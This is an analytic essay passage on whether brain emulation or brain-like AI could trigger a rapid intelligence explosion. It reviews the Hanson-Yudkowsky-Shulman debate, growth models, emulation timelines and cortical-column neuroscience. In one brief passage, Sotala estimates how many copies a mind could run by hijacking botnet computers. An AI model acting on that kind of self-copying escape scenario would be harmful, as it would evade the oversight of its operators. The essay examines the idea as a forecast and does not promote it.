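The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib, called this its craziest claim. He pointed to zoning rules, scarce raw materials and any essential task that emulations turned out to do badly, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Caplan doesn't estimate how much these bottlenecks would slow growth, but he is right about the printer, because the job takes five weeks only when every input is already to hand. That figure is therefore an upper limit on the speed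 of growth. The historical pattern is weak evidence too, because it rests on only two earlier transitions, to farming and to industry.

### The 2008 exchange

In late 2008 Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that a single self-improving AI might far outpace everyone else. Their blog posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller, later became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden, huge increase in ability. Hanson offered emulation as the case he understood best.

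Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, though perhaps far too expensive to compete with human workers. The news would attract enormous investment. He could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals.

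The next job would be to make emulation cheaper. Engineers would try one shortcut after another, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected the first few tenfold cost reductions to come easily and further savings to become hard to find. A few big insights would help, but most progress would come from thousands of small improvements, which tend to leak between competitors. The economy would grow faster as a result, with many firms and no single winner.

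Hanson's favourite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart set up a team to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team had many of the right ideas years before anyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The precedent has an obvious weakness, because Engelbart's tools could help his engineers but not replace them or add to their number.

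Shulman's reply depends on that difference. He asked what would happen once an emulated engineer became cheaper than a human one. Until then, a few thousand people of mixed ability would have been improving the software. From then on, the project could run copies of its best engineers, and it would be short of hardware instead of experts. A government could hand over much of a country's server capacity and put millions of copies to work immediately. A private firm could raise money by selling games, music and books made by its emulations, without disclosing who had made them.

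Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. A firm that makes cheap emulations earns profits, but profits alone don't make it better at finding the next improvement, and rivals can invest in research too. Using its own emulations as researchers also costs the firm the rent that others would pay for them. Shulman answered that money would buy the leader far more research, since only the leader could spend it on cheap emulated researchers while everyone else had to hire people. Miller objected that a rival with good prospects could still borrow all the money it needed. Shulman replied that this would work only if lenders trusted the borrower to repay them and the borrower could approach them without the government seizing its technology.

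Hanson is right about how to account for the cost of research, but Shulman's argument is about its speed. Even a rival with unlimited credit needs time to catch up, and how much that delay matters depends on how far the leader gets in the meantime.

### How fast could emulations improve their own software?

Shulman wrote down a simple model of this. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, measured in researcher-years of work already done. Let *h* be the amount of hardware, which he treats as fixed in the short run, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. The number of researchers at work is then *h* times *e*, and knowledge grows at the rate:

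ds/dt = h·e(s)

Because *e* depends on *s*, progress speeds up further progress. Researchers learn how to run emulations with less computation, so the same hardware can run more emulated researchers, who learn faster.

Shulman didn't say how strongly *e* depends on *s*, so suppose, for example, that efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, so that twice the knowledge allows twice as many researchers on the same machines. Suppose also that people have put in 10,000 researcher-years (1,000 people working for ten years) by the time emulated engineers become worthwhile.

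A project that starts with 1,000 emulated researchers increases its stock of knowledge at a continuously compounded rate of 10 per cent a year, so the stock doubles about every 6.9 years. With 1,000,000 researchers, growth is a thousand times faster, and the stock doubles about every 2.5 days.

Now suppose that efficiency grows only as the square root of knowledge, so that the project needs four times the knowledge to run twice as many researchers. The million researchers still start quickly, doubling the stock of knowledge in about 3 days and their efficiency in about 7. But the next doubling of efficiency takes about 15 days and the one after that a month, with each taking twice as long as the last.

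| Efficiency (*e*) rises with... | Starting researchers | First doubling of *e* | Thousandfold rise in *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1,000 | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| Knowledge | 1,000,000 | 2.5 days | 25 days |
| Square root of knowledge | 1,000 | 20 years | 20,000 years |
| Square root of knowledge | 1,000,000 | 7 days | 20 years |

The million researchers would take either 25 days or 20 years to make a thousandfold improvement, depending on the assumption used, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Shulman thought that enough hardware would set off an explosion. In his model, more hardware speeds up every stage by the same factor but does not change whether returns diminish. Hanson expected easy savings to come first and hard ones later, which implies that returns would diminish.

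The example also relies on simplifying assumptions. It treats a million researchers working for under four days as equal to 1,000 working for ten years, which assumes that nobody duplicates work or waits for a colleague's result. It puts all the hardware into research and none into testing. It also sets no limit on efficiency, so in the fastest case efficiency would double more than 140 times in a year, which no real software could do.

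The most doubtful assumption is that experiments take no time. To find out whether a shortcut drives an emulation mad, engineers have to run the altered mind for a while and watch. If they want to see a month of its life, the test takes a month at normal speed, and a project that relies on such tests cannot double anything in 2.5 days. Running more copies would not shorten the test, but running the emulation at 1,000 times normal speed would cut it to about 43 minutes.

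However, faster hardware of the right kind may be hard to get. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that computers have gained power mostly by doing more things at once, which helps only with work that can be split up. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a task can be shared among *n* processors, the task runs 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. If 1 per cent of the work has to be done in sequence, even a million processors give a speed-up of less than 100. The same arithmetic applies to a million researchers whose project includes indivisible steps.

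The model also shows why Hanson and Shulman could agree on so much and still expect different outcomes. If efficiency doubles every few days, a rival one year behind has lost the race. If 1,000 researchers need seven years to double it, a one-year lead gives an efficiency advantage of only about 10 per cent, which leaks could easily erase. Either way, emulations would eventually outnumber people and think faster than them. Hanson and Shulman disagree about how long this would take and whether one group would control it.

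### Would cheaper emulations become smarter ones?

Yudkowsky had another objection to Hanson's scenario. He was not much impressed by emulations that merely copy people, which he called "more of the same but faster". But Hanson had assumed that engineers could cut the cost of an emulation by several factors of ten, and Yudkowsky did not see how they could do this without understanding the software well enough to write an AI of their own. He argued that anyone who could make emulated minds a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also upgrade them.

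Hanson answered that the early savings would come from removing unneeded detail. The first successful emulation would probably include far more physical detail than it needed, because its builders would not know which details mattered. They could remove some chemistry and check that the person still behaved normally, without learning how the person thinks. This is a good answer for the early savings, but it gets weaker as the unneeded detail runs out. Further cuts would mean replacing groups of simulated cells with something simpler that does the same job, and engineers would need to know what that job is.

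It may be possible to improve emulated minds without understanding much about how they work. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a project could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies of one mind, delete all but the best performers, copy those and repeat. The project could also change the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic differences. Shulman expected most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and the project would need only those few.

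Shulman also proposed that a project could save an emulation at its most rested and alert, make a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. He thought this could multiply output several times over. It would require emulations that don't mind being deleted, and he expected groups of such copies, which he called superorganisms, to outcompete emulations that did mind.

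In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objected that copies working on different tasks will learn different things, and that there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that knows it all. A project that keeps returning to a single saved copy loses most of what the others have learned. He thought contracts and property rights would secure most of the same gains at lower cost. His objection bears on how large such groups would grow, but not on Shulman's experiments on copies. The bigger obstacle to those experiments is ethical. Yudkowsky had already complained that Hanson's plan for cutting corners amounted to torture and murder, and Hanson replied that an emulation might volunteer.

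### Which advantages come with the copy

Sotala compiled a fuller list of ways a digital mind might outdo a human one. Some require only an exact copy of a brain, while others depend on being able to change it.

| Advantage | Example | Open to an unmodified copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Two seconds of experience for each one of ours | Yes, if the hardware is fast enough |
| More parallel power and memory | Following more trains of thought at once | No |
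| Better algorithms | Swapping a mental routine for a quicker one | No, though trial and error may find some |
| New mental modules | A sense that perceives computer code as we perceive colour | No |
| Adjustable motivation | Never getting bored | Partly, by restarting from a rested copy |
| Copying | A trained worker in the time it takes to copy a file | Yes |
| Perfect co-operation | Copies that give themselves up for the group | Partly, if the original has the right values |
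| Better communication and shared skills | Passing on a skill as a file | No |
| Fewer human biases | Weighing evidence without wishful thinking | No |

Sotala shows that even small advantages can add up. A mind that runs 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them each year. As evidence of what better algorithms can do, he cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. This supports the hope that *e* will rise quickly, but the people who made those improvements understood the problem they were solving. Sotala thinks self-improvement may be harder for emulations than for AI that engineers have designed to be easy to modify.

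Copying also has limits. Sotala estimates that a mind that hijacked as many computers as the largest known botnets contain could run 12,000 copies of itself. He assumes that personal computers will become a hundred times more powerful and that the mind needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s. His lowest figure for an emulation is 100,000 times higher, so the same network would run a single emulated person at about an eighth of normal speed.

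### From emulation to greater-than-human intelligence

Chalmers, a philosopher, does not count speed as intelligence. He uses AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Engineers can usually make a system more capable by improving its program or learning algorithm, but making an already accurate brain emulation more accurate only brings it closer to the person being emulated. Chalmers therefore concludes that emulation "on its own is not clearly a path to AI+".

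He thinks it would help greatly in finding one. Emulated researchers, working fast or in large groups, might design a better kind of AI much sooner than people could. Engineers might also learn how to modify emulated brains, or use them to work out how thinking works. In the 2008 debate, Hanson had expected AI to remain very hard even for emulations. Shulman asked him whether he really could not build a superhuman AI within a month if he could study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, describes emulation as "not a stable resting point" for a similar reason.

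If this is right, emulation leads to greater-than-human intelligence through some other method, and the hope of succeeding without understanding the brain applies only to creating the emulation. Someone, though not necessarily a biological human, still has to work out how to build a better mind.

Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Thorstad has since disputed the thesis, and Chalmers admits that it could fail. A system 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker might design a successor only 5 per cent more intelligent than itself, and that successor might manage an improvement of only 2.5 per cent. If the gains kept halving, no system in the series would be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent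 than the original maker. Even so, Chalmers argues, a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

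## The case that there will be no quick jump

Few people who expect no quick jump think machines will stay below human level forever. Some think brain science moves too slowly and unevenly to identify a basic unit soon. Others think improvement gets harder the further it goes, so a machine slightly better than people would take a long time to become much better. A newer argument is that ordinary AI will reach human level before brain emulation does, leaving little use for emulation.

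### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft and founder of the Allen Institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's forecast that machines would surpass human intelligence by about 2045. They argued in MIT Technology Review that faster computers would not be enough, because somebody also has to write smarter software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three sources of such software they considered: a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent engineered from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045.

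Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each step takes more work than the last. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, but they wrote that evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually (quoted in Kling, *The Complexity Brake*). If that is right, premise 1 of the repeated-unit argument fails, and a researcher who understood one circuit would still have nearly all the others to work out.

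*Existential risk from AI*, a collection of extracts, also doubts that anyone can predict when discoveries will be made. It describes long stretches of slow laboratory work broken by "unpredictable flashes of insight". One of its examples is the discovery that the cortex has columns.

They also didn't think that copying a brain would avoid the problem. A scan gives the structure, but a modeller still has to know how each part behaves. They compared this to simulating a bird in flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Like Hanson's comparison with porting software, this is a fair answer about the brain's overall design, but it doesn't explain how the parts behave.

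The neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that working through every possible interaction among the 2 million neurons of a visual cortex would take about 10 million years, even if the methods improved as fast as computer chips have. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes his calculation, which starts from the number of ways a set of parts can form groups. That number rises from 5 for three parts to 115,975 for ten.

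A repeated unit would greatly reduce the number of groupings researchers have to study. A hundred different parts can form groups in about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ ways. If the hundred parts are instead ten copies of one ten-part module, researchers have 115,975 groupings to study inside the module and another 115,975 among the ten modules. How much complexity slows research therefore depends on how varied the brain's parts are, and Allen and Greaves asserted that variety without measuring it.

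### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained a week later that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. His main argument was that the brain must reuse the same patterns on a massive scale. He reasoned that if every circuit had its own design, the full design of the brain would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the genome, which has to contain that design, holds only tens of millions of bytes once repetition is removed. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the Al Fin blog, quotes this argument at length.

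The science writer Matt Ridley, reviewing Kurzweil's 2012 book, found this persuasive and put the figure at 25 million bytes. That is two bits for every million of the brain's 100 trillion connections. Kurzweil was right that genes can't specify the brain's wiring one connection at a time.

But the same 25 million bytes leave room for a great deal of variety. Split among a thousand different designs, they would give each one 25,000 bytes, about as much as 4,000 words of English. Some of the genome builds the rest of the body, so the true allowance is smaller, but a brain with hundreds of specialised parts would fit. Kurzweil's argument refutes the claim that every circuit has its own inherited design, but it doesn't come close to showing that the brain is built from a single unit. His count of the units also changed, from about a billion pattern recognisers in the 2011 reply to 300 million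 in the book a year later.

He also cited the cerebellum, with its billions of repeated patterns of neurons, as evidence. The Al Fin post rightly warned against treating the cerebellum as a guide to the rest of the brain. People can live without a cerebellum, so its regularity is weak evidence about the parts they think with.

Kurzweil based his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which information technology improves exponentially. Allen and Greaves had objected that this is not a law of physics and could stop holding. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, which predicts the behaviour of a gas very well although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. The comparison works fairly well for the price of computing, which thousands of separate projects push down and which is easy to measure, but nobody has a similar measure of how well scientists understand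 the cortex. AI Impacts raised a similar objection to Allen's side, arguing that without some measure of how far brain science has to go and how fast it is moving, slow progress doesn't rule out success by 2045.

One reader of Kling's blog replied that the world looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. That seems to me the best hope for those who believe in a basic unit, since a good theory can make a lot of detail unnecessary.

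Fifteen years on, Allen and Greaves look right about the brain, since nobody has yet produced a working theory of the cortex. But their claim that advanced software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition looks wrong, because engineers built today's AI models without one.

### Thorstad on growth

Allen and Greaves wrote mostly about reaching human-level intelligence, while the philosopher David Thorstad's 2024 critique of the idea of an intelligence explosion focused on what would happen afterward. He argued that a machine could become vastly more intelligent than people only if improvement kept accelerating for a long time, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had given enough evidence to expect that.

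Good ideas tend to get harder to find. Thorstad's main example, from research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is that doubling the density of a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Performance can also grow more slowly than the resources used to achieve it. Chess programs, for example, have needed many times more computing for each similar gain in rating. Bottlenecks slow progress further, because the slowest part of a process sets the pace for the whole. Physical limits, such as the size of an atom, also slow it.

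The chess example is weaker than it looks. Players' ratings are on a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of *d* points gives odds of winning of roughly:

odds = 10^(d/400)

A player 400 points ahead therefore has odds of 10 to 1, and one 800 points ahead has odds of 100 to 1. Steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds, so whether returns diminish depends on which scale is used. Intelligence has no agreed scale, which is a problem for Thorstad and Chalmers equally.

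Defenders of a fast takeoff have a better answer to the chip example. They can argue that diminishing returns at the rate Thorstad cites would not stop an intelligence explosion if AIs did the research. Chip density kept doubling for decades despite diminishing returns because the industry kept hiring. If the number of researchers per doubling rose 18-fold over about twenty doublings, each doubling took about 16 per cent more researchers than the one before. That is hard to sustain with human workforces, which grow slowly. But if the researchers are AIs running on the chips they design, and each doubling lets twice as many of them run, the supply of researchers grows by 100 per cent while the need grows by 16 per cent. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes 14 months and the one after that 8 months.

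There would be no quick jump if the difficulty of designing a mind rose steeply enough with its intelligence. The writer Ramez Naam suggested that it might rise with the square of intelligence. He concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That can't be quite right, since by the same rule the team could never have built the AI. His calculation leaves out time. If every doubling of intelligence takes four times as much work as the last, and the workforce is twice as capable, each doubling takes twice as long, so progress continues but keeps slowing.

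In this simple model, progress speeds up if the factor is below two and slows down if it is above. Nobody knows whether the factor for AI research is above or below two.

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. The chip calculation, like Solomonoff's, leaves out the time that factories need. AIs could improve their software without waiting for new chips, as defenders of a quick jump usually reply, but software experiments would still take time and compete for a limited number of computers. These delays would probably stretch an intelligence explosion from days to months or years, which is still quick by most standards.

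Thorstad's argument is weakest against Byrnes, whose predicted jump doesn't depend on machines improving themselves. Bostrom similarly argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that if one missing insight is all that holds AI back, a system could leap from below human level to far above it once somebody supplies that insight. Averages from the chip industry can't rule out such a leap, but they suggest it would be unusual, so anyone who predicts one needs specific evidence that the brain contains such an insight.

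### Emulation decades away

Copying a brain takes a lot of laboratory work, though it does not depend on anyone finding a simple insight. Schons expects a well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young zebrafish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

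He calls these figures optimistic, and his error bars are very wide. Costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take another ten years and the human one another 20 to 50, so the first human emulation might not arrive until the 2090s. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI* gives Sandberg's median date for the technology as 2064.

Schons considered whether AI would bring these dates forward and concluded that it would help with parts of the work without transforming the whole process. Emulation requires dozens of steps, many of which have to happen in order, and the slow ones involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. Much of the skill also takes years of lab work to learn, and researchers might still discover that a neuron model needs hundreds of molecular measurements rather than the few they had hoped for.

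In a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, djbinder concludes that emulation will come too late to matter. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* identifies the author only by that username. Djbinder accepts dates like Schons's for a world without advanced AI, and adds that these dates usually refer to running a brain for a few seconds. Most proposed emulations leave out long-term learning. A copy without it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories and would be useless as a researcher.

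djbinder then supposes that AGI arrives tomorrow and puts everything it has into emulation. Analysing the scans would become almost free. What remains is physical:

| Step | Time with advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and change with experience | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan and emulate at least one mouse, and check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

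The steps must be done in order, because a mouse emulation tests nothing until the neuron models work, and few people would want to destroy a human brain in a scan that had never succeeded on a mouse. Together, the steps would take 7 to 20 months. djbinder considers about six months a very optimistic lower limit and more than a year realistic, since each failed attempt takes weeks or months.

djbinder thinks emulations would be worse than the AI that helped to make them. If they were better, even a year's delay might not matter. The brain evolved under tight physical limits, and much of it deals with things other than abstract thought. A faithful copy would inherit this design, and djbinder estimates that it would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a human worker for the same amount of thinking. Engineers can also redesign an ordinary AI much more easily than they can alter an emulation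 without damaging the mind.

The memo allows one way for emulation to matter: a worldwide halt to AI development that lasts long enough for emulation to catch up. djbinder puts the chance that emulations would be useful in principle at 10 per cent and the chance that politics would allow such a halt at another 10 per cent, or 1 per cent together. Spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months. Suppose the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month and emulation takes *T* months to build. Finishing Δ months earlier then makes the difference with a probability of about:

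Δ · h · e^(−hT)

This is largest when *h* equals 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 months it comes to less than 1 per cent even then.

These numbers are rough, and the two guesses of 10 per cent have no calculation behind them. djbinder wrote the memo with help from Anthropic's model Claude, which produced most of the appendices. A commenter who agreed with the conclusion said that almost nobody was reading it. The argument about timing is much stronger because it assumes only that brain tissue takes months to process and that ordinary AI keeps improving in the meantime.

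### What AI does without emulation

By late 2026, the second of these looks hard to doubt. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

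The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on ordinary professional work, using tasks from its own research (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings.

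AI that doesn't emulate the brain can help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but it is still worse than a competent employee at other tasks. A human emulation that arrived today would be useful for those tasks, but one that arrives in the late 2040s would have to compete with AI that has had twenty more years of progress.

The proof also affects Byrnes's case, because he had used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can resist enormous effort and still have an elegant answer. The first half of that claim still holds. The problem went unsolved for more than a century and a half, so a lack of success so far is poor evidence that a problem has no solution. But a theorem about prime numbers cannot establish whether the cortex runs a simple algorithm.

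Byrnes had expected current AI to help researchers only modestly, much as search engines do, and the proof is evidence against that. AI that can help settle a problem like this one might also help find his missing algorithm, if it exists, which would make the jump he predicts come sooner. This weakens his argument only slightly, because he has also said that it hardly matters who makes the discovery.

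### Could AI revive the argument by speeding up neuroscience?

djbinder estimates that advanced AI would speed up neuroscience enough to cut the wait for brain emulation from decades to a year or two. But that shorter wait would start only once machines had reached roughly human level by another route. Emulation could then add to what machines can do, and some people might want it for its own sake, but it could no longer be what first took machines past human intelligence.

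Brain-like AI is a more promising candidate than emulation, because testing a learning algorithm doesn't require slicing up a brain. An AI researcher could read the existing papers, propose an account of what the cortex computes, write it as a program and see whether it learns. In this respect the work is more like mathematics, where AI has done very well, than like emulation. It could still stall if the papers leave out something that only new experiments would reveal.

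djbinder estimated what the brain might yet contribute to AI. Neuroscience supplied the original idea of a neural network, but djbinder could find almost nothing that it had added in the past five years, and put its likely contribution to future progress at about 3 per cent, with zero the most likely single value. A more generous calculation allows for a sudden discovery. If each decade brings a 20 per cent chance of an insight that saves five years, the expected saving is one year per decade, or 10 per cent.

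An average like that leaves out the sudden jump that worries Byrnes. In this example, neuroscience contributes nothing four times out of five, and the fifth time it brings five years of progress at once. Such a jump is still possible now that capable AI exists, but it would start from a higher point. A brain-like system would have to beat machines that already prove famous theorems before anyone could credit the jump to understanding the brain.

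## Does the cortex have one reusable unit?

The forecast that brain-like AI will quickly pass human level depends on the premise that the brain reuses one basic unit, or a few. Most of the evidence comes from the cortex. Under a microscope, a patch of cortex that handles vision looks much like one that handles touch. According to *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*, neuroscientists have disagreed for close to a century about whether the cortex is a set of specialised areas or something more uniform.

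### Mountcastle's columns

In the mid-1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered fine electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When an electrode went straight down, the cells along its path tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body, but when it went in at a slant, the responses changed abruptly about every half millimetre. Mountcastle called these vertical groups of cells columns. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found similar groups in the visual cortex, where cells stacked above one another tend to respond most strongly to edges tilted at the same angle.

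In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that local circuits all over the neocortex process signals in much the same way. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex" (reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*). On this view, the motor cortex controls movement because of what it connects to, and anyone who worked out one local circuit would learn a great deal about all the others. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes some of the anatomy behind the proposal. A cylinder of cortex about 30 micrometres across seemed to hold about 110 neurons wherever anatomists counted.

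Hawkins later took Mountcastle to mean that every region runs a common algorithm. Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle claimed only a similar kind of processing. That is a weaker claim, because two circuits could both amplify faint signals and suppress noise while computing quite different things. Mountcastle was also more cautious in *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), where he wrote that modules are basically alike within one large structure but may differ between structures in their cells, their connections and how they process signals.

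Mountcastle's theory used columns of two sizes, which may help explain why later writers disagree so much about the unit. Kurzweil's module of 100 neurons is about as big as Mountcastle's minicolumn, a cylinder of 110 neurons. Hawkins's column is about a thousand times bigger.

### A structure without a function?

In the title of a 2005 review, the vision researchers Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams called the cortical column "a structure without a function". Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe three problems with treating the column as the cortex's building block, and say that seven decades of improvements in methods have not solved them.

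One problem with treating the cortical column as a reusable unit is that nobody can find its edges. Neurons' responses change abruptly from one column to the next, but stained tissue shows no boundary there. Mountcastle hoped that minicolumns would be the real anatomical units, with stronger connections inside each one than between neighbours. But later measurements showed that about 90 per cent of a minicolumn's synapses link it to neurons more than 100 micrometres away.

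Many areas also don't respond in columns. The primary auditory cortex, for example, has several maps of sound features, but they often cover only some of the layers.

The last problem is that columns vary between species, and even between individuals, without any obvious effect on what the animals can do. Rats have cells that respond to edges at particular angles, but the cells don't form columns. In many monkeys, cells in the visual cortex form alternating bands according to which eye drives them most strongly. About 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys examined had no such bands, and others had them in only part of the visual cortex, yet their vision was intact. A structure that healthy animals can do without is unlikely to be the basic unit of vision.

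Haueis and Margulies conclude that neuroscientists should stop using "column" to name a universal building block, though they accept that columns exist and are worth studying for other reasons. Horton and Adams thought that searching for a common block was a mistake and that researchers would have to describe each area's circuits separately. If they are right, understanding the column would not provide a shortcut to brain-like AI.

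### The canonical circuit

Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin proposed a different unit in 1989, based on recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Their canonical circuit is a pattern of wiring between cell types. It has no fixed size or edges, so the missing boundaries are not a problem for it.

The thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, sends the cortex a weak signal that arrives mainly in layer 4. Layer 4 passes it up to layers 2 and 3, whose cells amplify it by exciting one another and exchanging signals with layer 5. Inhibitory cells suppress activity at the same time, so weakly active neurons fall silent and only patterns that match the circuit's existing connections grow strong. Layer 5 then sends the result to layer 6 and to structures outside the cortex.

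The circuit seems to work beyond the area where Douglas and Martin found it. In 2007 Heinzle and colleagues used the version from cat visual cortex to build a successful model of the frontal eye field, a region that helps primates direct their gaze. Haueis and Margulies say it is still an open question whether all mammals share the circuit.

Even if they do, an engineer could not write a program from the wiring diagram alone. It shows which groups of cells excite or inhibit which others, but circuits with the same diagram can do different jobs if their connections have different strengths or follow different learning rules. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, wrote that researchers still disagreed about whether a single repeated circuit existed, both as anatomy and as a function, nearly four decades after the idea appeared. *A Theory of How Columns in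 the Neocortex Enable Learning...*, a paper from Hawkins's group, says people have doubted Mountcastle's idea because it has been hard to imagine one function that could serve every kind of perception and thought.

### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The ferret experiments that impressed Bostrom test uniformity more directly, by giving a piece of cortex input from a different sense and observing how it develops. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* traces the method to work on newborn hamsters, in which surgeons damaged one of the eye's normal targets and cut the nerve fibres that bring in sound or touch. Fibres from the eye then grew into the vacant part of the thalamus. Mriganka Sur's group applied the method to the hearing pathway in ferrets, so that the auditory cortex received signals from the eye without being operated on itself.

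Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns to four of these ferrets when they were adults. They found cells in the auditory cortex that preferred stripes at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. These cells were as selective as those in the visual cortex of normal ferrets, and they formed a map in which neighbouring cells tended to prefer similar angles.

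The map was cruder than a normal one. In the visual cortex, cells' preferred angles rotate around points called pinwheel centres. The visual cortex of normal ferrets had 4.5 of these per square millimetre, while the rewired auditory cortex had 1.1. Patches of cells that prefer similar angles were also larger and less regularly spaced in the rewired cortex. Its sideways connections had changed too, and on several measures were between those of normal auditory and normal visual cortex.

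Sur's colleagues then tested whether the animals could use this cortex to see. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained ferrets to go left when they saw a light on the normal side and right when they heard a sound. They then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. An animal that experienced it as a sound should have gone right. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) reports that they went left, so they seem to have experienced it as a light. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals could no longer respond properly to those lights. Before that, they could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with the normal pathway.

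Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but think people read too much into them. Detecting a light is a simple task that doesn't require a map of angles, so the behaviour doesn't show that the animals used the map. They also quote the experimenters' explanation that primary sensory areas may perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

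That explanation still supports a shared unit within the sensory areas, but much of what sets people apart depends on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean knew of no published case in which researchers had successfully routed vision there. They also point out that chemical signals shared by the visual and auditory pathways helped guide the eye's fibres, and the prefrontal cortex may not have the same signals.

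### The visual cortex of blind people

*A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* describes how, in people blind from birth or early childhood, large regions that normally respond to sight respond to many kinds of sound and touch. In one experiment, blind people reading Braille made twice as many errors when researchers disrupted their visual cortex with magnetic pulses as they did with a sham pulse. Other researchers have linked activity in blind people's visual cortex to language, arithmetic and memory. If cells that normally detect edges can learn to process language, it is much more plausible that the whole cortex uses a single learning algorithm.

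Makin and Krakauer doubt that they can. Most of the unusual activity is in the higher visual areas, which may respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. The magnetic pulses could have spread to other regions. Pulses over the visual cortex also disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the area that handles touch from the reading hand, which would be strange if the visual cortex were only helping with touch.

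Evidence also suggests that touch signals reach the visual cortex without major rewiring. *How learning to read Braille in visual and tactile domains reorganizes the sighted brain* describes sighted adults whose middle occipital gyrus, a visual region, became more active during Braille reading within their first week of lessons. A week seems too short to grow many new long-distance connections, so the lessons probably strengthened existing ones. However, activity alone doesn't reveal what information a region is handling, as *The transformation of sensory to perceptual braille letter representations in the visually deprived brain* notes.

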